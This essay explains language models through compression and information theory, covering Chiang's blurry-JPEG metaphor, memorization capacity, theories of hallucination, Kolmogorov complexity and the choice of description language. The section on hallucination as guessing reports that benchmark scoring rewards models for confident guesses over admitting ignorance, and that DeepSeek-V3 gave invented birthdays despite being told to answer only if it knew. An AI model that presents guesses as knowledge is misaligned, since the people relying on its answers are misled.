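Chiang begins with a 2013 case in which workers at a German construction company photocopied a floor plan. The plan showed three rooms with areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three were labelled 14.13. To save space, the photocopier stored a single version of any regions of a scanned page that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike. The wrong numbers were printed sharply, so the workers were less likely to notice a problem than if the copy had been blurry.

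Chiang then imagines someone who is about to lose internet access and has a server with 1% of the space needed to store the web. She stores statistical regularities in the text instead of the words, and later uses them to rebuild answers. Because 99% of the original is gone, she should expect a lot of the rebuilt text to be made up. He thinks that ChatGPT's "hallucinations", as a language model's plausible but false statements are usually called, are compression artefacts of this kind. Because they are grammatical, a reader can detect them only by checking the original.

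The metaphor allows for understanding. Chiang says that the best way to compress a file of a million worked sums would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. His evidence that language models hadn't done so was GPT-3, which usually got two-digit sums right but got only 10% of five-digit ones right, apparently because it didn't carry the 1. Current models do arithmetic far better than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so we can infer little about them from this failure. Chiang's point about paraphrase holds up better. We take a student who recites a textbook word for word to be learning by rote, so a program that rewords its sources looks as if it understands them, even if it rewords them only because it couldn't store the original words.

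Chiang also said he would give up the metaphor if models could write text good enough to train new models. Developers now train models on such text. DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the output of a larger model. But developers usually filter this output first, for instance by keeping only solutions that reach the right answer. The filtering adds information that the first model's weights didn't contain, so training on filtered output is weaker evidence against the metaphor than training on unfiltered output would be.

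### Replies to Chiang

Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) objects that a JPEG is meant to recreate one particular picture, whereas people could write a good encyclopedia article on any topic in many different ways, and ChatGPT needs to produce only one of them. The post compares training to making orange juice concentrate. Training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from juice, and the chatbot adds fresh randomness when it writes. This works well for style but produces errors in facts such as a birthday, where only one date is correct.

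The computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, in *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, accepts the comparison but sees the loss as useful. He describes both JPEG compression and language-model training as replacing one probability distribution with a more compact one. The compact version can drop things the original contained or give high probability to things the original never contained. Cho says people often call the second effect hallucination, but it also lets a model write a good sentence that nobody has written before. A model that matched the original distribution exactly could only repeat its training text.

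In *chatgpt simulacrum*, Domenic rejects the comparison to a lossy JPEG and prefers to think of a language model as a simulator. The model continues whatever situation the prompt sets up, and the helpful assistant is one of many characters it can play. This explains why a model may fail a word problem as the assistant but solve it when asked to play an algebra teacher, which the JPEG comparison wouldn't lead us to expect. But the simulator view doesn't explain why a simulated historian gets dates wrong. The simulator must store its facts somewhere, so we still have to ask what it has lost.

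### Rate and distortion

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed in the 1950s, describes lossy compression as a trade between two quantities. The rate is the number of bits kept per item, and the distortion is the average error after reconstruction, on whatever measure of error we choose. For a list of random decimal digits, we can let the distortion D be the share of digits that come back wrong. The lowest possible rate is then

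R(D) = log₂ 10 − h(D) − D log₂ 9,

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). Perfect recall takes 3.32 bits per digit. If 10% of the digits may be wrong, 2.54 bits are enough, and if half may be wrong, 0.74 bits. At 90% the rate is zero, because guessing does equally well. Removing the last 10% of errors therefore takes more bits than going from pure guesswork to getting half the digits right.

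Choosing a measure of distortion is much harder for text. If we count wrong characters, a faithful paraphrase is far more distorted than a copy in which the photocopier turned 17.42 into 14.13. Chiang would rank them the other way, since he accepts rewording and objects to fabrication. To measure distortion his way, someone would have to decide which differences in meaning matter, and the answer depends on the reader.

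Training determines by default what a language model keeps. Henry Conklin explains in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that information is worth keeping if it helps to predict the next token. By this measure a wrong birthday is a small error, because knowing the right one of 365 days saves about 8.5 bits, and only where that person's birthday appears, while a rule of grammar saves bits on every line. Conklin adds that later training on human preferences changes what counts as distortion, because the model then keeps what helps it produce answers people prefer.

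*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) reports that training brings models close to a theoretical limit called the information bottleneck. A model at this limit has discarded as much as it can about its input without losing what helps it predict what comes next. The paper also reports that how close a model comes to this limit predicts its benchmark results, even across different families of models. This supports describing training as lossy compression. But the limit concerns prediction, and a model could reach it and still get most people's birthdays wrong.

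### How much the weights can store

Researchers measure how much a language model can store by training it on facts that no rule could predict. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, plus a working city determined by the employer. One person's details take about 48 bits to state. Allen-Zhu and Li put the details into short biographies with varied wording, trained models from scratch on the biographies, and calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict the details as well as it did. Models of many sizes and designs stored about two bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit per weight when each appeared 100 times.

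The trained models could also answer questions about these people, so they had stored facts and not just wording. One sample biography is about 330 characters long and takes over 2,600 bits as plain text. A network that kept only the 48 bits of fact would be a very lossy copy of the text, even though it lost none of the facts.

How many facts a model stores also depends on the rest of its training text. With each useful fact appearing 100 times, making seven-eighths of the training text junk cut the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a marker similar to a website's name in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

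In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was drawn at random from a set of 2,048, so each sequence contained 704 bits. After training, they subtracted each sequence's total surprisal under the model from 704 to get the number of bits about that sequence that the weights supply. As the training set grew, the sum across all sequences rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at roughly 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

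*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of two to four bits per weight, well below the 16 bits that a weight usually takes up on disk. Estimates of how much of the world's knowledge would fit are less certain. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that seven billion weights could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. They estimate the length of these sources at 20.5 billion words, which means they assume less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. They state this as a belief and didn't measure it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a much less optimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion weights.

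We can compare these capacities with the size of a real training corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with eight billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A token of English averages about four characters, so the corpus is around 60 terabytes, or 480 trillion bits. Compressing it to 8.3% of its size, Chinchilla's rate for Wikipedia, would still leave about 40 trillion bits. The weights could hold 0.07% of that if they held nothing else, much less than the 1% that Chiang's imaginary server had room for.

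The same figures are evidence against calling the model a copy. Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, while the standard compressor LZMA2 compressed it to 23%. If that difference held for the whole corpus, a model of this size would save about 68 trillion bits compared with LZMA2, more than 2,000 times what its weights can store. If a passage occurs only once, storing it in the weights can't save more bits than it takes up there, so nearly all the saving must come from things that recur, such as grammar, common facts and widely repeated passages.

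### Recovering training text

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that they do this more when the model is larger, when the passage appeared more often in training, and when the prompt includes more of the passage.

Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a set of web text and cut it into 64-token passages. They gave each model the first part of a passage, for example 32 tokens, and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the rest. Models trained on very small sets completed every passage. Models trained on large sets completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen. They completed these passages because the text was predictable, so the completions weren't evidence of memory. The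 result applies to text without duplicates, but real corpora contain many.

Detecting that a model was trained on a passage is easier than extracting the passage from it. Morris and colleagues tried to tell training passages from new ones by their surprisal, and scored the results on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. They scored 96 with a model of 1.56 billion weights trained on 19 million passages, and 55 with the same design trained on 171 million. At 3.6 bits per weight, the first model could store about 300 bits per passage and the second about 33.

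### False statements as storage errors

*Do You Remember?* (2026) extends Chiang's idea, claiming that hallucination in every generative system results from lossy compression followed by decompression. On this view, developers who use human feedback or fact-checking to reduce false statements are treating the symptoms. The paper predicts more errors about rarely mentioned things, but so does almost any theory of hallucination.

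Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, make a narrower claim that is easier to test. They imagine N questions, each with one of K equally likely answers. A learner sees the answers to M of them, can keep B bits, and must answer every question. Its error rate is at least

(M/N) δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N)(1 − 1/K),

where δ(*r*) is the lowest distortion possible at a rate of *r* bits per fact. The term with δ covers facts that the learner saw but stored too roughly, and the other covers guesses about facts it never saw. With 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits of memory, the formula gives these results:

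| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Errors on seen facts | Errors on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the learner sees more facts, its overall score improves slightly, but its recall of those facts drops sharply. With 250 seen facts, the overall error rate is 88% if each fact answers only one question, but 72% if rules let the learner work out ten answers from each. Understanding therefore reduces false statements about things that can be worked out from other facts, but not about things that can't, such as birthdays.

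Wang and colleagues tested the idea by teaching existing models random pairs of names and digits through small add-on sets of weights. As the number of pairs grew, the error rate on those pairs rose towards the 90% expected from guessing, and the rise came later with larger add-ons. The models failed sooner on reworded questions than on direct ones. The pattern fits the theory, though the size of an add-on is only a rough guide to how many bits it can store.

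Lossy storage explains why a model gets a fact wrong, but a model that is missing a fact could also decline to answer. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) explain why it might not. They consider a model that has seen every true fact, can reject any claim, and only has to score how likely each claim is to be true. They prove that when true claims are very rare among plausible ones, the best use of limited memory is to give the same high score to all the true claims and some false ones. With *b* bits of memory per fact, the model gives that score to a fraction 2^−*b* of the false claims.

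In one experiment, Guo and Li taught a model 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. There are ten trillion such numbers, so with ten bits of memory for each true number, an ideal model would accept about ten billion false ones, or a million for every true one. By Guo and Li's bound, a model with the same memory that forgot half the true numbers could accept as few as about 2.4 million false ones, still almost 500 for each true number it recognised. Storing the list exactly takes about 31 bits per number. If the ideal model recognises every true number, the false ones it accepts have the same score as the true ones, so no cut-off on the scores can remove only the false ones.

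Guo and Li also trained small networks from scratch on 15,145 random strings of letters. The networks scored some false strings as high as true ones and used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. Penalising the networks more heavily for missing true strings made them accept many more false ones.

### False statements as guesses

Other explanations don't involve storage limits. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala consider facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. They show that a well-calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match how often things are true, should hallucinate such facts at a rate of at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses an old statistical result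 that the share of things seen once estimates how much remains unseen. A calibrated model must leave some probability for unseen birthdays, and its training data gives it no way to distinguish the correct ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of them at OpenAI, extend this to other errors by comparing writing with judging. Suppose we use a model's probabilities to sort an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The share of false statements that the model writes is then at least

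2 × (its error rate as a judge) − (true statements ÷ false statements) − (miscalibration).

A model can only guess whether a given date is the birthday of someone it has never read about, so it is wrong half the time. There are 364 false dates for each true one, so if the model is well calibrated, nearly every date it writes will be wrong. It could avoid this by always writing "I don't know", but it would then predict text badly.

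Later training could teach models to answer "I don't know" when they are unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point more on average than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty, and think that adding a few hallucination tests won't be enough.

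### Evidence that separates the explanations

The four theories lead to different expectations about which errors remain and what would reduce them.

| Theory | Errors it predicts | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Facts the model has seen but stored roughly | More memory, or rules that link facts |
| Guo and Li | Confident acceptance of false claims, even when the model may decline | More memory for those facts |
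| *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* | Facts that are rare or absent in training | More mentions of each fact |
| Kalai and colleagues, on exams | Guesses where the model could have declined | Scoring that rewards admitting ignorance |

The experiments with name–digit pairs show that memory matters, because models made errors on facts they had been taught, and made fewer with larger add-ons. Neither rarity nor exam scoring would explain that. But the models had to answer, so the experiments can't show how many errors would have disappeared if the models could have declined. The experiments also used random facts and very little memory. Guo and Li found that their add-ons stored only about 0.2 bits per weight, against about two for networks trained from scratch.

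An example from Kalai and colleagues supports the exam theory. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. The photocopier would have printed the same wrong number each time. A model whose answers vary this much has spread its probability over many dates, so its uncertainty was detectable, but it still gave a date. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that training on human feedback reduces hallucinations, including common misconceptions. This counts against the claim that such training treats only symptoms, unless only the loss of facts counts as a cause.

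Guo and Li's theorem limits how much a change in scoring can reduce false statements. A model that used its memory perfectly still could not distinguish some falsehoods from facts, so no change in scoring could make it reject those falsehoods without also rejecting some of the facts. Nobody has measured what share of an ordinary chatbot's errors are of this kind.

Some errors are not caused by lost text. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials, although the word was in the question. If a web page gives the wrong birthday, a model that stored the page perfectly would repeat the mistake.

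## Can the shortest description be found, and does it depend on the language used?

Chaitin judges a theory by the length of the program that states it, and Sutskever's argument uses the shortest program for a body of text. Both rely on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No program can compute this length for every string, and it depends on the programming language.

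### Why no program can compute it

The proof adapts a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to the Oxford librarian G. G. Berry. The paradox concerns the phrase "the smallest number not nameable in under twenty words". English has only finitely many phrases of under twenty words, so some numbers have no such name, and one of these is the smallest. But the phrase itself names that number in nine words. Chaitin's version, in *The Limits of Mathematics*, is "the first positive integer that you can't name in a billion words".

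"Printable by a program of a given length" has a precise meaning, unlike "nameable." Suppose a 10,000-bit program could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of any string.

1. There are only finitely many programs shorter than a million bits, and infinitely many strings. Some strings therefore have a complexity of at least a million bits.
2. We could write a second program that goes through all strings, shortest first, and uses the first program to compute the complexity of each. It prints the first string it finds with a complexity of at least a million bits, and stops.
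3. The second program consists of the first program (10,000 bits), a search loop (say 1,000 bits) and the number one million (20 bits). Its total length is about 11,020 bits.
4. A program of 11,020 bits would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program can't exist.

Making the first program longer doesn't avoid the contradiction, because we can raise the threshold too, and doubling the threshold adds only one bit to the second program. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, gives a stronger version of the theorem: a program that is right whenever it answers can give the complexity of only finitely many strings.

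### Upper bounds without certificates

Any program that prints a string gives an upper bound on the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and a shorter program gives a tighter bound. We can search for shorter programs mechanically by running every program up to slightly more than the string's length for one second each, then two seconds each, and so on, keeping the shortest that has printed the string. The bound never rises, and after some finite time it equals the Kolmogorov complexity.

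We can't tell in general when the bound has reached its final value. Some shorter programs may still be running, and no general method can decide whether a running program will ever stop (Alan Turing's halting problem). If we could tell when the bound was final, we could run the search until then and so compute Kolmogorov complexity after all. A time limit doesn't help either. Vitányi shows that whatever limit and margin we choose, the bound will still be too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings.

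Mathematical proof has a similar limit. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows by counting that almost no string of a million bits can be shortened much. But *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) explains Chaitin's result that a sound formal theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than the theory's own plus a constant. If it could, a short program could search the theory's proofs for the first one showing that some string needs over a million bits, and then print that string, which is the same contradiction as in Berry's paradox.

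Failing to compress something therefore doesn't prove that it has no pattern. An ordinary file compressor can't shorten the binary digits of π, although a short program can print them. Vitányi assumes that natural data contain few regularities of this kind, in which case a good compressor comes close to the true complexity. He also reports that a program can quickly produce a fairly short list of candidate descriptions that is certain to include one almost as short as the shortest possible. In general, though, nobody can tell which candidate it is.

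### The invariance theorem

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

|K_A(*x*) − K_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*.

To derive this, we start with the shortest program for *x* in language B and put a translator in front of it, which is a program in A that reads and runs programs in B. The result is a program in A that prints *x*, so K_A(*x*) is at most K_B(*x*) plus the length of the translator. Swapping the languages gives the opposite bound, and *c* is the length of the longer translator. The translators are the same for every string, so *c* doesn't depend on *x*.

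The invariance theorem requires languages in which translating a program from another language adds at most a fixed length. Vitányi's counterexample is a machine that runs a program only if it is written twice in a row. This machine can compute everything an ordinary one can, but the shortest program for each output is twice as long.

The constant matters less as the complexity grows. Kolmogorov thought that reasonable languages would nearly agree on the complexity of *War and Peace*. At one bit per character, the novel's roughly three million characters take about three million bits, and a 100,000-bit translator could change that by only about 3%. But if the shortest program for a string is a few hundred bits long, the same translator makes the theorem useless. Vitányi similarly criticizes researchers who estimate the complexity of very short strings from the output of many tiny machines.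 Their strings have at most five bits, while the constant they ignore is probably well over 100 bits.

### A language designed for one string

Müller shows in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* how large the constant can be. Let *s* be the result of a million fair coin tosses. In an ordinary language, the shortest program for *s* is almost certainly about a million bits long. But we can design another language in which the one-bit program 0 prints *s*, and 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. The new language can do everything the ordinary one can, and the shortest program for any string is at most one bit longer.

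| String of a million digits | Ordinary language (bits) | Language with a command for *s* (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1010... | about 200 | about 201 |
| *s* | about 1,000,000 | 1 |

The alternating string is simpler than *s* in the first language but more complex in the second. This is consistent with the theorem, because a translator from the second language to the first must contain *s*. A change of language is certain to preserve a ranking only if the difference between the two complexities is greater than the combined length of the two translators. Here the difference is about 999,800 bits, and the translators total just over a million bits.

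The new language breaks the rule that sender and receiver must fix their code before they see the data. If someone had chosen the one-symbol command before tossing the coin, the chance that the command would print *s* would have been 2^−1,000,000. But the rule doesn't help when two hypotheses fit the data so far. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) considers a string that begins with ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. In a language with a basic command for "ten zeros, then ones", the second program can be shorter. Solomonoff's method can therefore predict a zero next in one language and a one in the other, even if both languages existed before the data.

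The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit every emerald seen so far. The second seems more complicated to us because we have a short word for green, but a language could have "grue" as a basic word instead.

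### The search for a natural machine

Müller looked for a mathematical reason to prefer the ordinary language. He proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. An ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate one that runs the new language, while that machine can imitate an ordinary one with one extra bit. He therefore imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine, where each bit can turn it into a different universal machine. The machines that turn up most often in the long run would count as natural. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these frequencies, would then give a measure that didn't depend on any particular machine.

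The method fails because the frequencies don't exist. Müller constructs an endless sequence of machines in which each is very likely to turn into the next, and the later ones are almost certain to. A process that starts at the first machine has a probability of at least 0.29 of following the sequence forever without returning. Some smaller classes of machines have long-run frequencies, but choosing a class is another arbitrary decision. Müller argues that other attempts will run into a similar problem, because we can always rename the strings. If we swap the names of *s* and the alternating string throughout, there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original names.

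Leike and Hutter (2015) consider, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, requiring a machine to have short translators to and from some reference machine, but point out that someone would still have to choose that reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives only a partial answer, that a class of machines suited to induction can't allow arbitrary weights.

### Badly chosen priors

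A bad choice of machine does limited harm to a method that only predicts. Leike and Hutter note that the choice changes the number of wrong predictions in a predictable sequence by at most a constant. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, also has to act, and a bad choice can do it permanent harm.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. A habit that gets only every third digit right is worse than guessing at random, which gets half of them right. Leike and Hutter construct a prior, an initial set of probabilities for possible worlds, that makes AIXI keep this habit anyway. The prior gives a high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent keeps the habit, but stops all rewards forever if the agent breaks it. AIXI therefore never breaks the habit, and never learns that doing so wouldn't end its rewards.

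This prior can arise even when the translators in both directions are short. If AIXI keeps the habit whenever it expects an average reward above 1/1,000, the bad machine needs only ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. To imitate the bad machine, the ordinary one needs enough bits to describe the habit, which can be few if the habit is simple. A small constant in the invariance theorem therefore does not protect an agent that doesn't explore.

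Leike and Hutter also examine a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg, which adds up an agent's rewards across all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. If the measure and the agent use different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. On a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which undermines Hutter's earlier argument that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, and say that extra exploration would reduce the problem. But any test of understanding that weights tasks by their simplicity also has to specify a language, and that choice could change which agent does best.

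### Does more data remove the dependence?

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, and that we can lengthen any sequence by putting existing knowledge in front of it, even all of science. With enough added knowledge, the choice between any two machines fixed in advance stops mattering. But however much we add, someone could still design a machine that predicts a different continuation.

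Defenders of Solomonoff's theory answer the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. They answer the charge that nobody can compute these predictions by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that they can't rely on both answers, because the approximations don't always converge. The exact predictions eventually agree but can't guide anyone, and people who use the approximations may reach conclusions that depend on the language they chose.

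*Solomonoff induction* (2026), which cites the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg on the choice of machine, agrees that the invariance theorem falls far short of guaranteeing the same predictions, but is more positive about the theory as an ideal that practical methods can approximate. Neth's dilemma is most serious for someone who wants one set of starting probabilities for all of science. We can compare two learners by applying the same approximation to both, though the result will still depend on that approximation.

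### Should we prefer weak hypotheses to short ones?

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett questions whether learners should seek short hypotheses. He claimed in the title of a 2023 paper that the best choice of hypothesis is "the weakest, not the shortest". In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), he measures a statement's weakness by the size of its extension, roughly the number of more detailed statements compatible with it. In his view, a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out least among those that fit the known cases.

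As a simplified example, suppose a visitor to a street of ten houses learns that people in the first house take their shoes off indoors. She could conclude that people on this street take their shoes off, or only that people in the first house do. If each house can have shoes on or off, there are 1,024 possible streets. The first conclusion is shorter but is true of only one of them, while the second is true of 512. Bennett would prefer the second, because it is no more specific than the evidence requires. He claims that no other criterion needs fewer examples to generalise, assuming all tasks in his framework are equally likely.

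A defender of MDL can reject that assumption. If all 1,024 streets are equally likely, we can't infer anything about the other houses from the custom in the first, so there is no regularity to learn. In a town where neighbours share customs, the shorter conclusion is the better bet. MDL also counts the bits needed to describe the data using the hypothesis. When the visitor has seen all ten houses, the weaker conclusion leaves nine customs to record, at one bit each. The shorter one leaves none if it is right, but needs a list of exceptions if it is wrong.

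This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because MDL can penalise an overconfident rule only after exceptions appear. Until then, a defender of MDL is assuming that the world tends to follow rules that are short in her language. She can't prove this, just as Bennett can't prove that all tasks are equally likely. Weakness also depends on the language used, because Bennett counts statements in a fixed vocabulary.

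### Which comparisons survive?

Once we fix how to record the data, we can compare two models by L(D|M) without choosing a language for the models themselves.

The length of a model's description, L(M), is harder to compare because it depends on the language used. Suppose one astronomer describes planetary orbits with ellipses and another with combinations of circles, and their language has a short command for circles but none for ellipses. Defining an ellipse might take 500 extra bits. If ellipses then save two bits on each observation, they give the shorter total once there are more than 250 observations, and the language no longer affects which description is shorter. With only 20 observations, the choice of language could determine which astronomer seems to understand the planets better.

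More data also helps to distinguish a rule from a stored list, because the difference in their lengths eventually exceeds the length of any fixed translator between languages. But if two compact rules predict equally well and differ by only a few bits, more data won't settle which is simpler. Wilkenfeld is therefore right that the choice of language matters little for rich data, but this doesn't help with his daughter's understanding of why he was late, which involves a single event. A shared code makes such comparisons repeatable, but it may still favour one description over another.

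Limiting the running time makes the shortest description computable. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) defines a version of complexity that counts only programs that finish within *n* steps. We can compute it by running every candidate for *n* steps, and as *n* increases it falls to the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. A time limit also suits a measure of understanding, because it excludes the short program that finds a soundness proof by brute force. Running every candidate is still impractical for long programs, since there are 2^100 candidates of exactly 100 bits. The result depends on the time limit as well as the language.

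### The KoLMogorov Test

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a sequence of numbers and asks it to write the shortest program that prints it. Each program may run for up to five seconds. The length of a correct program is an upper bound on the sequence's complexity. In general, the test can't run out of room for improvement, because no method can certify that a program is the shortest.

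The researchers used recorded speech, Wikipedia text and human DNA, mostly in pieces of 128 bytes. They also generated synthetic sequences with random programs in a small programming language of their own, which has commands for operations such as counting, repeating and interleaving. One example sequence takes 592 bits in full, and gzip can't shorten it. A language model with an arithmetic coder needs 416 bits, not counting the model's weights. A program in the small language needs 320 bits, 181 of which list 22 numbers with no obvious pattern.

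The table shows how often three models wrote a correct program. The last column gives the average length of the correct programs for synthetic sequences, divided by the gzip-compressed length of the same sequences. The researchers trained SeqCoder-8B on a million examples from their synthetic language.

| Model | Speech, 8-bit (%) | DNA (%) | Wikipedia (%) | Synthetic (%) | Length relative to gzip |
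|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 15.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 33.3 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 36.4 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 44.7 | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 92.5 | 0.56 |

The percentages for natural data overstate how well the first two models did. Yoran and colleagues examined samples of the models' correct programs by hand and found that more than 95% of those for natural data just repeated the input in some form. GPT-4o's correct programs for Wikipedia text were on average nearly twice as long as the gzip versions of the text. Only about 20% of the sampled programs for synthetic sequences were repetitions, so the models had found some of the patterns in those sequences.

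Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. SeqCoder's failure to transfer its skill is more informative about this kind of training. More synthetic examples helped it with short pieces of natural audio, but all versions did badly on longer ones. When a smaller version was given the result of each line as it wrote a program, its accuracy on 64-byte audio sequences rose only from 6.5% to 8.7%.

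The choice of language also affects the last column of the table. Yoran and colleagues measured the length of the Python programs after compressing them with gzip, which they say is poorly suited to such programs, but they measured SeqCoder's programs with an encoding designed for the small language. That language has short commands for exactly the operations that generated the synthetic sequences. Some of SeqCoder's advantage in length therefore comes from the encoding. With sequences this short, the overhead of a less suitable language can easily exceed the saving from finding a pattern.

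## How much of a description is rule and how much is noise?

Even if we agreed on a language and could find the shortest program for a string, the program's length wouldn't measure how much there is to understand. The shortest description of a million fair coin tosses is about a million bits long, but it contains no rule. Several mathematicians and physicists have therefore tried to divide the shortest description into a part that contains the rule and a part that contains the noise. Two-part MDL does this for models chosen in advance, such as biased coins. Kolmogorov and his successors allowed any model that a program can describe.

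We can compare their proposals on three strings of a million digits. The first is all zeros. The second alternates between 1 and 0 but has 100,000 wrong digits at random places. The third records fair coin tosses.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

In 1974 Kolmogorov suggested using a set of strings as a model. To describe a string *x* with a set S, we describe the set and then give the position of *x* in a list of its members, which takes log₂|S| bits if the set has |S| members. The structure function gives the fewest bits the position can take when we have α bits for describing the set:

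h(α) = min { log₂|S| : *x* is in S and K(S) ≤ α }.

Suppose any simple set takes about 200 bits to describe. If we treat the alternating string with errors as a member of the set of all million-digit strings, we need a million bits to give its position in the set. The set of strings that differ from 1010... in exactly 100,000 places takes hardly any longer to describe, but the position then takes only about 469,000 bits. Nothing else about the string follows a rule. We can still shrink the set by saying which half of it contains the string, then which quarter, and so on, but each bit we add to the description of the set now saves only one bit in the position, so we are just copying the string into the model.

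On a graph of the structure function, a rule therefore appears as a steep drop, and copying appears as a steady slope where each extra bit of α lowers h(α) by one bit. The rule is complete at the smallest α for which α + h(α) falls to within a small constant of K(*x*). *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes that a program can only approximate the function from above, as with Kolmogorov complexity.

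*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, reprints the only account of the structure function that Kolmogorov wrote, a short abstract that distinguishes two kinds of randomness. A string is random in a "negative" sense if it merely lacks a simple definition. It is "probabilistically random" if the graph of its structure function reaches a simple set early and then slopes steadily, as it does for coin tosses.

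### Sophistication and effective complexity

Moshe Koppel's measure, sophistication, uses functions instead of sets. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi defines it as the length of the shortest function *f* that produces *x* from some input *d*, where *f* and *d* together are no longer than the shortest description of *x*. The function is the rule and the input is the noise. Vitányi requires *f* to give an answer for every possible input. Without this restriction, *f* could be a general-purpose interpreter, and its input could contain the whole program for *x*, including the rule. The same *f* would then work for every string, so every string would have a sophistication of about zero.

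The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd used probability distributions to define their measure, effective complexity, and Ay, Müller and Szkoła made the definition precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008). A distribution E is a good theory of *x* if it gives *x* a probability not much below 2^−H(E), where H(E) is the entropy, or average surprisal, of E, and if K(E) + H(E) is at most slightly greater than K(*x*). The effective complexity of *x* is the smallest K(E) among the good theories.

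The table applies all three measures to the three strings.

| String | Set | Function | Distribution | Rule (bits) | Noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | That string alone | Prints as many zeros as its input specifies | Always zeros | about 200 | 0 to 20 |
| 1010... with errors | All strings with 100,000 errors | Changes the digits its input lists | Each digit wrong with probability 0.1 | about 200 | about 469,000 |
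| Coin tosses | All million-digit strings | Copies its input | Fair coin | about 200 | about 1,000,000 |

The noise for the zeros varies because Vitányi treats the number of repetitions as noise, and writing the number one million takes 20 bits. He proves that switching between sets, distributions and functions changes the rule's length by at most about the logarithm of the string's length.

The rules for all three strings are equally short, but the rule for the string with errors saves about 531,000 bits, while the rule for the coin tosses saves none. The length of a rule therefore measures how much someone would have to learn before only noise remained, not how useful the rule is.

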